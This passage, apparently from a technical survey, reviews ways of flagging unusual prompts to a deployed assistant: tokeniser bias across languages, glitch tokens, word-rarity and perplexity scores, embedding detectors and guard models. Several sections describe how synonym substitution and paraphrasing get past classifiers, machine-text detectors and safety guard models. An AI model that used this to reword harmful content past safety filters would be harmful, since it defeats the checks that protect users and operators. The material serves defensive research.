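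| Arabic | 5.85 | 5.87 | 2.00 |
| Polish | 3.49 | 2.90 | 2.37 |
| Hebrew | 3.64 | 2.27 | 1.68 |
| Amharic | 1.90 | 1.13 | 1.12 |

Two of these tokenisers encode ordinary Arabic very compactly, but MiniCPM5's gives it about as few bytes per token as scrambled English. Polish also gets fewer than 2.69 bytes per token with MiniCPM5, even though it uses the Latin alphabet. MiniMax's tokeniser encodes Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, almost entirely byte by byte. The minimum is one byte per token, so scrambling an Amharic message could hardly lower its value, and no threshold would separate ordinary Amharic from scrambled Amharic.

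Zychlinski and Kainan propose adding a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, as a fix. It has few tokens for Chinese or Arabic characters and splits the bytes of most of them across several tokens. Decoding each token separately turns every fragment into at least one character. A three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, so the decoded text is at least six characters long, twice the original length. The ratio of decoded length to original length is 1 for plain or encoded English, so the operator can set aside prompts with a higher ratio and apply the threshold only to the rest.

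This prevents many false alarms, but it leaves the Chinese and Arabic prompts unchecked. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test encoded prompts in those languages. A strict cut-off at 1 would probably also set aside an English message with an emoji, which GPT-2's tokeniser usually builds from bytes.

*Tokka-Bench* cites a 2023 finding by Petrov and colleagues that some languages need up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same content. This inequality is hard to remove, and unequal amounts of training text are only part of the cause. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found wide differences even between tokenisers with the same amount of data, vocabulary size and training procedure.

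*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) changes the merging procedure to make token counts more equal across languages. But when *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) enlarged the vocabulary of such tokenisers from 45,000 to 135,000 tokens, the gap between English and the Southeast Asian languages tested grew by 36%. The method limits only how badly the worst-off language does, so English can still gain more from the extra tokens.

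Any detector that treats short tokens as suspicious will therefore flag speakers of some languages more often, whatever they ask. Unseen-word counts are also biased by language, because a Polish message consists almost entirely of unseen words if the archive is in English. The bank can collect a separate reference corpus for each language, but it usually can't change the tokeniser of a model it rents.

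### Tokens that the model has hardly seen

A token can also be in the vocabulary but rarely or never appear in the model's training data. Developers often fit the tokeniser and train the model on different text. A string that is frequent only in the tokeniser's text gets its own token, but the model learns almost nothing about it. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which can make some models produce nonsense.

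Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find under-trained tokens without the training data. A model adjusts each token's embedding during training, but if a token never occurs in the data, its input embedding stays close to its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo picked the 2% of tokens whose embeddings most strongly suggested under-training and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. Typically, 0.1–1% of the vocabulary met this criterion.

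OLMo v1.7's training data are public, so its embeddings could be compared with the actual token counts in them, and the two correlated strongly across ten orders of magnitude. The repetition test, run on all 49,575 eligible tokens, confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of these were among the 2% with the most suspicious embeddings.

Comparing models that share a tokeniser supports the explanation. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers used the same dataset for the tokeniser and the model, had only 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo v1.7, which uses essentially the same tokeniser but different training data, had 178.

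Measures based on tokens can miss under-trained tokens, even though these are unseen relative to pretraining. An OOV count over the vocabulary is zero, as usual. "SolidGoldMagikarp" has 17 characters in one token, so it looks very ordinary by characters per token. A count of unseen words would catch it in the bank's traffic, and an operator with a list of under-trained tokens could look it up.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share of faulty tokens, 17.2% for Llama 3.1 and 11.9% for Qwen3.8. It counts a token as faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or state its length. Models can miscount the letters of familiar words, so these percentages don't measure how many tokens are new to the model.

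Tang and colleagues replaced faulty tokens with other tokens that spell the same string, which fixed 85% of them on average across ten models. This shows that the fault often lies in the token rather than the string. For example, a model described a game about building forts when given "fortawesome", which is a single token, but correctly described a library of icons when given "fort awesome". An operator that runs its own model could therefore repair many such prompts instead of rejecting them.

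For models with public weights, embeddings might also be used to estimate the frequencies that developers don't publish, at least for tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the bytes that appear only in characters without a token of their own. The frequencies they inferred from embeddings agreed with their estimates from public text to within about 12% for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B. For two other models, the most frequent tokens had smaller embeddings than moderately frequent ones, and the method underestimated the bytes' frequency by a factor of 50 or more. An operator would have to check each model's inferred frequencies against public text before relying on them.

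## Tests with reworded text

People can word the same request in many ways, and can make very different requests with the same everyday vocabulary. Word counts therefore miss unfamiliar requests written in common words and flag familiar requests written in rare ones.

### Same meaning, different score

The bank's job prompt is an unfamiliar request in common words. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives another example from a public test set: "What's the weather right now in Berlin?" A model without live data can't answer it, but every word is common on the web, so a larger frequency table would only make the question look more ordinary.

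The opposite error occurs with the earlier pair from Chang and colleagues, "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic". Suppose that "the" scores 3, "was" 4, "dog" 6, "happy" 7, "beagle" 10.5 and "ecstatic" 11.5. The rarity score is then 5.0 for the first sentence and 7.25 for the second, although they mean nearly the same thing. Vocabulary drift, which leaves out "the" and "was", gives 6.5 and 11, doubling the gap.

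Chang and colleagues consider the sensitivity to word choice useful because models often react differently to different words, even when the meaning is similar. Their argument is fair if the operator wants to predict wrong answers, but if the operator only wants to keep an assistant on topic, flagging an on-topic prompt because of its wording is a false alarm.

### Replacing rare words and checking the verdict

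Word frequency has worked well for a related task, which is to recognise texts that someone has altered to mislead a classifier. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, studied programs that replace words in film reviews with synonyms, so that a classifier misjudges whether the review is positive. Their detector tries to undo the change:

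1. Find every word that occurs less often in the classifier's training data than a set threshold.
2. For each of these words, collect synonyms from a dictionary and similar words from a table of word embeddings. Swap in the most frequent candidate if it is more common than the original word.
3. Run the classifier on both the original and the new version.
4. Flag the text if the classifier's confidence in its first verdict falls by more than a second threshold.

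In one example, the classifier labels "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. After a program changes "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", the classifier labels the review negative with 56.3% confidence. The detector replaces the two rare words with "smart" and "sweet", and the label returns to positive with 99.9% confidence.

This method uses rarity better than an average score does, because a rare word alone doesn't get a text flagged. The detector might replace "ecstatic beagle" with "happy dog", but a classifier should label both sentences positive, so the text would pass. The detector also compares each text with a reworded version of itself, whereas a rarity score has to be unusual compared with the scores of other texts.

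Mozes and colleagues tested the method on IMDb reviews and on SST-2, which consists of single sentences from reviews. They chose the confidence threshold so that the detector flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. The frequency gap below is the mean natural-log frequency of the replaced words minus that of their replacements. A gap of 2.5 means the new word is typically about 12 times as rare.

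| Program | Gap, IMDb | Detected, IMDb | Gap, SST-2 | Detected, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | 83.5% | 3.3 | 61.3% |
| Prioritized | 4.0 | 92.0% | 3.3 | 74.7% |
| Genetic | 2.8 | 81.5% | 2.5 | 57.0% |
| PWWS | 2.5 | 76.4% | 1.9 | 65.6% |

The false alarm rate was 9.3% on IMDb and 11.4% on SST-2. In six of the eight cases, the method caught more altered texts than a detector built from two BERT networks.

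Mozes and colleagues also tried a simpler version that replaces only OOV words, with random replacements. On IMDb, with two older types of classifier, its F1 scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.89 for the full method. Many of the altered words were therefore probably rare but known, and an OOV count would miss them.

The method can't be applied directly to a chatbot because it needs a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels with a confidence score, such as one that sorts requests by intent. It is also designed to detect misleading wording, not new subjects. It probably wouldn't flag the job prompt, which contains no rare words to replace.

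### Why programs pick rarer words than people do

The Random program picks both words and synonyms without using the classifier, yet it has the largest gap on IMDb. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the synonym lists. Writers usually start with the common word for something, and most of its synonyms in a thesaurus are less common.

In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in six programs, which they tested on three types of classifier. In 91% of the altered texts, the average word frequency was lower than in the original. The classifiers were also less accurate on texts with rarer words, so a program that searches for classifier mistakes will tend to choose rarer words.

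Counting pairs of neighbouring words raised the share from 91% to 93.5%. For example, changing "impressed" to "stunning" in "will be impressed by" introduces a more common word, but the resulting pairs, "be stunning" and "stunning by", did not occur in the training data.

People choose their words differently from programs when rewording text to mislead a classifier. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) compares 170 IMDb reviews that trained crowd workers altered by hand for this purpose with the output of four programs on the same reviews. The effect size d is the difference in means divided by a standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

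| Who or what chose the words | Frequency gap | Effect size d | Typical replacement is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Genetic | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| BAE | 2.0 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| SememePSO | 2.4 | 0.8 | 11 |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12 |

The gap for people is smaller on average and inconsistent, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, people picked a rarer word about 58% of the time, compared with 83% for TextFooler.

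A frequency detector can barely detect a gap this small. Suppose someone replaces 10 words in a 200-word review. The rarity score rises by 10 × 2.5 / 200 = 0.125 with TextFooler's gap and by 0.03 with the human gap. If the scores of single words have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier examples, the average scores of unaltered 200-word reviews have a standard deviation of about 0.14. The rarity score would then separate altered from unaltered reviews with an AUROC of about 0.73 when TextFooler makes the changes, but only 0.56 when people do.

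The substitution method should also work less well, because common replacement words stay above its frequency threshold. Its developers left open whether it works when the gap is small, and the study of human word choice did not test it. That study covers only film reviews and 43 participants, so the size of the gap may differ in other texts. Its participants were not trying to avoid rare words, but someone who knows that a detector relies on them can deliberately use common ones.

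### Paraphrasing can raise or lower perplexity

Perplexity accounts for context but also depends on wording. Some of the evidence comes from detectors of machine-written text, many of which rely on such text being unusually predictable. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine of them on texts in which synonyms had replaced about a fifth of the words. The AUROC of the seven detectors based on word probabilities fell by 0.17 to 0.29, while the two trained classifiers lost at most 0.03. The synonyms made both human and machine-written texts less predictable. A perplexity-based OOD detector treats low predictability as a sign that text is out of distribution, so the same change would cause false alarms on ordinary prompts.

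Perplexity tends to fall when a language model rewords a text. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 300 personal stories. For all three models, the revisions had lower perplexity under GPT-2 than the originals. The effect was large for GPT-5.4 (d = 1.18), moderate for Claude (0.44) and small for Gemini (0.19).

The rarity score would probably rise instead. When asked to improve the stories, the models used 8.4% fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", and their words were 8.5% longer on average. Suppose that function words make up half of a text and score 4, while other words score 8. The drop in function words alone would then raise the text's average score by about 0.17. If individual word scores have a standard deviation of 2, the average for a story of about 244 words would have a standard deviation of 0.13, which is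 smaller than that rise. A long complaint polished by an assistant could therefore look more ordinary by perplexity but stranger by word rarity.

In a smaller test in *Echoes in AI* (2025), Llama 3 paraphrased 10 human-written stories, and their perplexity fell by 15% on average. Their ranking by perplexity also changed considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between the original and paraphrased versions, which was not statistically significant. An operator who flagged the three stories with the highest perplexity might well flag a different three after paraphrasing. A measure of how unusual the plot is fell by only 4%, with a rank correlation of 0.75, though 10 stories are too few to compare the two correlations reliably.

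Shill and Nandi also show that a detector's measured performance depends on which texts the experimenter rewords. With one automatic rewording method, a detector's AUROC appeared to rise from 0.921 to 0.956 when only the machine-written texts were reworded. When the human texts were reworded too, the AUROC fell to 0.554, and the detector wrongly flagged 37% of the human texts. A fair test of an OOD detector should likewise reword both the in-distribution and the out-of-distribution prompts.

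### Comparing meanings

Embeddings should change less than word counts when a text is paraphrased. In van Nuenen's experiment, the average similarity between the embeddings of a story and its revision was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts.

*Trust The Typical*, by Ganguly and colleagues, presents T3, a detector that uses three embedding models. T3 draws a neighbourhood around each harmless reference prompt, just large enough to include a fixed number of other reference prompts. It then checks whether a new prompt falls into any of these neighbourhoods, and how many. It also draws a neighbourhood around the new prompt, based on the other prompts in the same test batch, and counts the reference prompts inside. This gives four numbers per embedding model. A statistical model fitted only to harmless prompts flags unusual combinations of the twelve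 numbers.

The paper describes its error rates as the share of harmless prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. The figures themselves suggest the reverse. One version has an error rate of 22.17% on OR-Bench, a test with 1,500 harmless and 600 harmful prompts. That is 133 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives the same percentage. The rates are therefore probably the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it flags 5% of the harmless ones. Read this way, the results for the other version are:

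| Harmful texts | AUROC | Missed at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Civil Comments (toxic online comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| OR-Bench (toxic prompts) | 0.934 | 25.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| XSTest (short unsafe prompts) | 0.580 | 87.6% |

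Some of the success on tweets and comments may be due to their style, which doesn't resemble that of instructions to an assistant. Several sets that resemble ordinary prompts were much harder. On XSTest, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text reached 0.842, far above T3. On pairs of good and bad answers that often differ by only a few words, no method, including T3, did better than chance.

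The evidence is more encouraging for keeping an assistant on topic. Nearly all the embedding methods that Ganguly and colleagues tried worked very well when the reference consisted of mathematics problems and the OOD texts were about subjects such as philosophy or cooking. A bank might not need a method as elaborate as T3 to recognise the job prompt.

T3 takes little compute compared with a large language model. On a data-centre graphics processor, it checked 64 texts in about 150 milliseconds, or 2.3 milliseconds each. That is roughly 200 times as long as the log detectors took per line on a desktop computer. T3 also needs relatively little reference data, reaching an AUROC of about 0.9 with 1,000 harmless examples.

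Its dependence on a batch is a bigger practical problem. A prompt's score changes with the other prompts in the batch, and a filter that has to classify each message on arrival can only use earlier traffic, most of which is ordinary. Without the two numbers that depend on the batch, the error rate rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%.

Ganguly and colleagues did not compare the same prompts before and after paraphrasing. Their closest test used 46 harmful requests in innocent-looking wording, on which T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and apparently missed only two. But the test had no harmless requests in similar wording, so T3 may have detected the style instead of the harmful intent. Their tests in more than a dozen languages have the same weakness. Each used harmful prompts in a different language but took its harmless prompts from the same collection, so high scores don't show that a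 harmless question in German would pass.

### Reading the answer as well

PROOD, short for "prompt-response out-of-distribution detection", also uses the start of the model's answer, which can resolve ambiguities in the prompt. Tint's example is a question about how to kill a "child", which can mean a person or a computer process. The answer usually shows which meaning the model used.

To use PROOD, the operator describes a category of unwanted prompts, such as "impossible to answer". Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the description and 200 that don't, and answers them all. PROOD joins the embedding of each prompt to that of its answer and fits one bell-shaped distribution to each group. For a new prompt, it uses these distributions to calculate the probability that the prompt and its answer belong to each group. It updates the probabilities after each token of the answer and stops once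 one reaches 99%. If neither does within 20 tokens, it lets the prompt pass.

Tint tested PROOD on questions that need unavailable tools (TrustLLM), on toxic and harmless prompts (OR-Bench) and on harmful instructions (AdvBench). The F1 scores were:

| Detector | Reads | TrustLLM | OR-Bench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked to judge | prompt | 0.805 | 0.911 | 0.784 |
| COOD, an earlier embedding method | prompt | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.871 |
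| COOD's scoring rule in PROOD | prompt and answer | 0.958 | 0.912 | 0.922 |
| PROOD | prompt and answer | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.934 |

The two middle rows suggest that the answer helps even with the same scoring rule, especially on AdvBench. PROOD's AUROC was 0.991 on TrustLLM and 0.979 on AdvBench.

PROOD's main limitation is that someone has to name each category in advance. A bank could write "unrelated to banking", but PROOD won't detect a kind of problem that nobody has described. Every category also needs its own synthetic prompts and answers, and the results depend on the quality of the embeddings. PROOD adds only modest computation at run time, because the assistant can keep the first 20 tokens of its answer if the prompt passes.

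Tint didn't test paraphrases. Having the detector read the model's answer might help, since two versions of a question should lead to similar answers. But the detector would then have to handle differences in how the model phrases those answers.

### Meaning-based detectors under paraphrase

Guard models, which judge whether a text is safe, are sensitive to such differences in wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model to paraphrase responses and checked whether six open guard models changed their verdicts. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

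Among responses that a guard model had confidently classified as unsafe, 36–75% had at least one paraphrase that it classified as safe. The reverse happened for less than 1% of confidently safe responses. The first range is probably imprecise, because round values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that the group was small. The measure is also strict, since one changed classification among several paraphrases counts as a failure. Still, a detector that misses a harmful text after an ordinary rewording makes the same kind of mistake as a word-counting detector.

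Pinneri and Louizos reduced the problem by training the guard models to give every paraphrase of a response the same score. The average share of responses with a changed verdict fell by 45–81%, and accuracy on a separate safety test improved for five of the six models.

The training didn't solve the problem of unfamiliar styles. When the researchers reworded responses as legal prose, Shakespearean English or pirate talk, the larger Llama Guard changed its verdict on 6.5% of confidently safe responses before the training and 10.0% after it. For the larger Granite Guardian, the share rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Both models became more likely to flag harmless text because of its style, as a rarity score does with the ecstatic beagle.

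## Studies linking rare terms to model errors

Flagging a prompt is useful only if flagged prompts get worse answers than the rest. Vocabulary drift hardly predicted which texts a fine-tuned classifier would get wrong. But Seegmiller and Preum (2026) found in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that large shifts in real prompts tend to come with worse answers from chatbots. For single terms, the closest evidence comes from studies comparing how often a term occurs in a model's pretraining text with the model's accuracy.

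### Early studies of counts and accuracy

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. They counted how often each whole number appeared in the Pile, the model's 800 GB of English training text, and asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, its average accuracy was 35.9%. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth. For addition, average accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. On the easiest task, converting decades to years, the gap disappeared once the prompt contained eight examples.

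Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so the OOV count is zero for all of them. The rarity score could distinguish them, but only if the operator leaves numbers unchanged. The normalisation used for logs replaces both 23 and 24 with 0, although the model's accuracy on them differed by more than 20 points.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) links accuracy on factual questions to the number of relevant documents in the training text. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The researchers used a program to identify the people, places and things in each document across 2.1 TB of text. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with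 about ten relevant documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000.

Before the model replies, an operator can't count the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, because that requires knowing the answer. The operator can tell from the prompt only how common the subject is. When subject and answer occurred together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned the subject no longer correlated with accuracy. A question about an obscure detail of Dante's life fits this case, because his name is common but the detail is rare.

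McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, separated the effect of an unusual prompt from that of an unusual answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks with a single correct answer and varied how probable either the input or the answer was as a piece of text. One task used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. These are GPT-4's results:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare |
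|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | answer | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | answer | 97% | 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | answer | 83% | 28% |
| Encode rot-13 | input | 21% | 11% |
| Give a public figure's birthday | input | 99% | 23% |

The probability of the answer mattered in every task that varied it. The probability of the input often made no significant difference, for example when GPT-4 had to reverse an ordinary sentence or put it into Pig Latin. Input probability did matter for birthdays, because no rule leads from a name to a date, so the model must have learned each one. A word score computed from the prompt is therefore more likely to predict errors on factual questions than on tasks that follow a rule.

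### Whether rare questions are simply harder

A correlation between frequency and accuracy doesn't prove that rarity causes the errors. Small and round numbers, for instance, are common in text and also easy to multiply. Because of possibilities like this, Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Questions about obscure subjects might also be inherently harder, in which case training on more text about those subjects would help less than the correlation suggests.

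Kandpal and colleagues tested in two ways whether questions with few relevant documents are simply harder. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but this is only weak evidence, because the people could read the relevant Wikipedia text and didn't have to remember anything. For a better test, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The questions were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the drop.

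More recent experiments also changed the training text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country they had seen more often. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, this tendency weakened and the models learned the task sooner. The selection may also have changed the text in other ways, but the result supports a causal effect of frequency.

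The same shortcut appeared in OLMo 2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the earliest available checkpoint of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison. The two larger models later learned to compare the sizes of countries correctly, but the two smaller ones never did. Old results from small models may therefore overstate how much frequency matters in larger ones.

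A rarity score would predict these errors poorly. France is the more frequent name, so a model that follows the shortcut answers "France" whether the question asks for the larger or the smaller country. That answer is wrong for "larger" and right for "smaller", but the two prompts differ by only one common word and would get similar rarity scores.

### Looking up counts in trillions of tokens

Researchers no longer need to scan a whole corpus for each new set of terms. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that counts any sequence of tokens in a corpus of a trillion tokens. It relies on a suffix array, a list of all positions in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows. For the six-word corpus "freeze my card close my card", the sorted list is:

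1. card
2. card close my card
3. close my card
4. freeze my card close my card
5. my card
6. my card close my card

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. "My card" begins entries 5 and 6, so its count is 2. The program finds the first and last matching entries by repeatedly halving the range it searches. With a trillion positions, each of these two searches takes about 40 steps.

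The index can also estimate the next token's probability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the program finds the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that occurs in the corpus, then calculates how often the next token follows that run. An operator could average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get a rarity score that depends on word order. But a token that never follows the matched run has a probability of zero, so the score would need a correction like the one for unseen words.

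*Counting Clues* (2025), which used the engine to count medical diagnoses, notes that a capital letter or a leading space changes a term's tokens and therefore its count, so it added up four versions of each term. The engine can also count how often two terms occur near each other, but only within a window of 1,000 tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) avoids the tokenisation problem by indexing the raw bytes, and its compressed index can stay on disk. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool for corpora of similar size that also allows inexact matches. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) shows users which passages of a model's answer occur word for word in its training text.

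All of these tools need access to the training data, so researchers can look up exact counts for OLMo 2 or GPT-J, whose data are public, but not for a model whose developer keeps the data secret. For those models, a public corpus might serve as a substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared the number of relevant documents for each question across five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A subject that is rare in one large web corpus is therefore probably rare in another. The substitute is least reliable for recent events and for subjects on which a developer has bought or generated extra data.

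### The same fact under another name

A word's count can differ from the count of the thing it refers to, because one thing can have several names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) kept the fact and the question the same and changed only the subject's name. The alternative names came from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. The test contains 15,888 pairs of names, and the 13 models tested included GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3 with 30 billion parameters and OLMo 2.

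Every model sometimes got a question right under one name and wrong under the other. Changes in punctuation, accents or capital letters did the least harm. Misspellings and other common errors did more, and aliases and abbreviations did more still. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Both "Jack" and "Back" are ordinary English words, so neither an OOV count nor a rarity score would reveal the problem.

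For the models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name occurred and how often the person or thing occurred under any name. Both counts correlated with accuracy, but each correlation was weak after controlling for the other count. For OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, these partial correlations were 0.083 for the name and 0.064 for the person or thing. The rarity score uses only the frequency of the name, so it misses some of the available information even when the word table is perfect.

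This analysis left out names that never occurred in the counted text, and only about 4,300 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name remained. It therefore can't show how models handle names entirely new to them.

### Newly coined words

Tests with new words come closer to that case. Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) collected 2,505 English words and phrases that became popular around 2020–2023 for *NEO-BENCH*. They took 100 sentences that each contained a new term and made a second version with an ordinary word in place of that term. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation services correctly translated 67–73% of the ordinary versions into Chinese, but only 34–47% of the versions with the new term. The substitutes weren't exact synonyms, so some of the new meanings may also have been harder to translate.

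Perplexity distinguished new words from ordinary ones fairly well. Zheng and colleagues put each new word and 5,000 common words into the same gap in a passage, then ranked them by the perplexity of the result under nine open models. The new words had an average rank of 463, compared with 45 for the ordinary substitutes. Within the new words, however, the order was wrong:

| Type of new word | Example | Characters per token | Perplexity |
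|---|---|---|---|
| New word for a new concept | long covid | 2.36 | highest |
| Blend of known parts | doomscrolling | 2.98 | lower |
| Old word with a new meaning | ice (petrol cars blocking electric-car chargers) | 3.24 | lowest |

The first type looked strangest but gave the best results, with 21.5% more good translations than the other two. Old words with new meanings looked the most normal and had the lowest share of correct definitions and translations. For instance, an "angel shot" is a code that tells a bartender a customer feels unsafe, but one model described a cocktail of whiskey and cream. The familiar words led the model to a plausible wrong answer, and they would also keep the rarity score low.

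Newer models still have trouble with newly coined words, at least in Chinese. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to define 4,759 recent Chinese expressions without first reasoning step by step. Kimi-K2.5 did best, with 67.7% correct, and GPT-5.1, now several versions old, reached 50.9%. The test had no matched set of ordinary words, so these figures don't measure how much novelty itself lowered accuracy.

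In this test, GPT-5.1 correctly defined 49.1% of newly formed words and 54.9% of old words with new meanings. When it had to choose which of four sentences used an old word's new meaning, it was right 96.5% of the time. Context seems to help a great deal, and a customer's message usually provides more context than a request for a definition.

A few of the expressions are numbers, such as "886" for "bye-bye", which sounds similar in Mandarin, and log-style normalisation would erase them.

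### Scrambled spelling and unfamiliar strings

Scrambled text produces the highest possible OOV rate, yet a capable model can often read it. In the rot-13 decoding test, for example, a model must recover "Well, it was not exactly planned" from "Jryy, vg jnf abg rknpgyl cynaarq". McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the test with o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy was 92% when the hidden sentence was probable and 47% when it was improbable, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4. All the inputs were gibberish, so a count of unseen words could not have predicted which ones the model would decode correctly.

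The instructions specified which cipher to undo, while a customer's typing error comes with no such explanation. But most typing errors change only a letter or two, and the models' tendency to produce probable text helps correct them. In one test, McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling, then had GPT-4 decode the encoded sentences. GPT-4 often restored the likely word, producing "a bridge of their own" instead of "a bridge of their owl". This was a mistake in a decoding exercise, but the same tendency would lead a model to treat "crad" as "card" in "I lost my crad".

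Some tasks don't require the model to know the words. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the word formed by the first letters of "trapelo ottaway amiably scholle troiani esqueda royster" ("toaster"). GPT-3.5 did significantly worse with such rare strings than with common words, but GPT-4 did not. An assistant would probably also do well at sorting a list of unusual surnames, despite the prompt's very high rarity score.

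### Unseen spelling, unseen concept and sparse knowledge

These results make sense only if we distinguish three situations. The first is an unseen spelling of a concept the model has learned, such as a typo. The second is an unseen concept, such as a product launched after pretraining. The third is sparse knowledge, where the concept appears in the training data but with few facts about it.

Suppose the bank compares four prompts with its own archive and with a public web corpus of a trillion words. Besides the Quillsaver account, it has just launched a loan called Bridge. The last word of each prompt is the one that matters, and the other five have an average rarity score of 6.0 in the web corpus. The frequencies are invented:

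| Prompt | Situation | OOV count, archive | OOV count, web | Rarity score, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how do I close my acount | unseen spelling | 1 | 0 | 8.0 |
| how do I close my Quillsaver | unseen concept, new word | 1 | 1 | 9.6 |
| how do I close my Bridge | unseen concept, old word | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| does my card work in Nauru | sparse knowledge | 1 | 0 | 7.6 |

The OOV count against the archive gives the same result for a harmless typing error, a new product and a small country. Against the web corpus, it flags only Quillsaver, because common misspellings and the names of countries occur on the web. The web-corpus count is the most useful of the three measures for finding unseen concepts, but it misses Bridge because its name is an ordinary word.

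The rarity score tends to be higher for subjects with little written about them, since people and places with rare names tend to have few facts recorded. Such subjects are very common. In the training corpus of *LMEnt* (2025), about three quarters of the 4.3 million subjects with at least one hyperlink have ten hyperlinks or fewer. But misspellings also raise the score. Here "acount" scores higher than "Nauru", although the model will almost certainly understand it. The score also can't detect a rare fact about a common subject.

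A flag for an unseen or rare term is therefore better used to start a search than to refuse an answer. Kandpal and colleagues found that models depended much less on the number of relevant training documents when a search program supplied a relevant document with the question. For Quillsaver, the bank could add the product's terms and conditions to the prompt. If the flagged word is a typo, the search takes a little time and the customer still gets an answer.

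## Evidence from the prompts of deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used reviews, news articles or questions written for tests. Users of a working chatbot write more freely, and the mix of prompts changes as new people join. WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, captures some of this variety and change. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for consent to use their data. They recorded the time of each message and the user's anonymised IP address and rough location.

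### How far real prompts shift

Seegmiller and Preum took the opening prompts of 479,000 English WildChat conversations, written between April 2023 and May 2024, and compared them in three ways:

- They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months, and compared earlier months with a later one (64 settings).
- They treated each internet address as a user and grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. This gave eight usable groups (56 settings).
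- They compared prompts from nine places, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo (72 settings).

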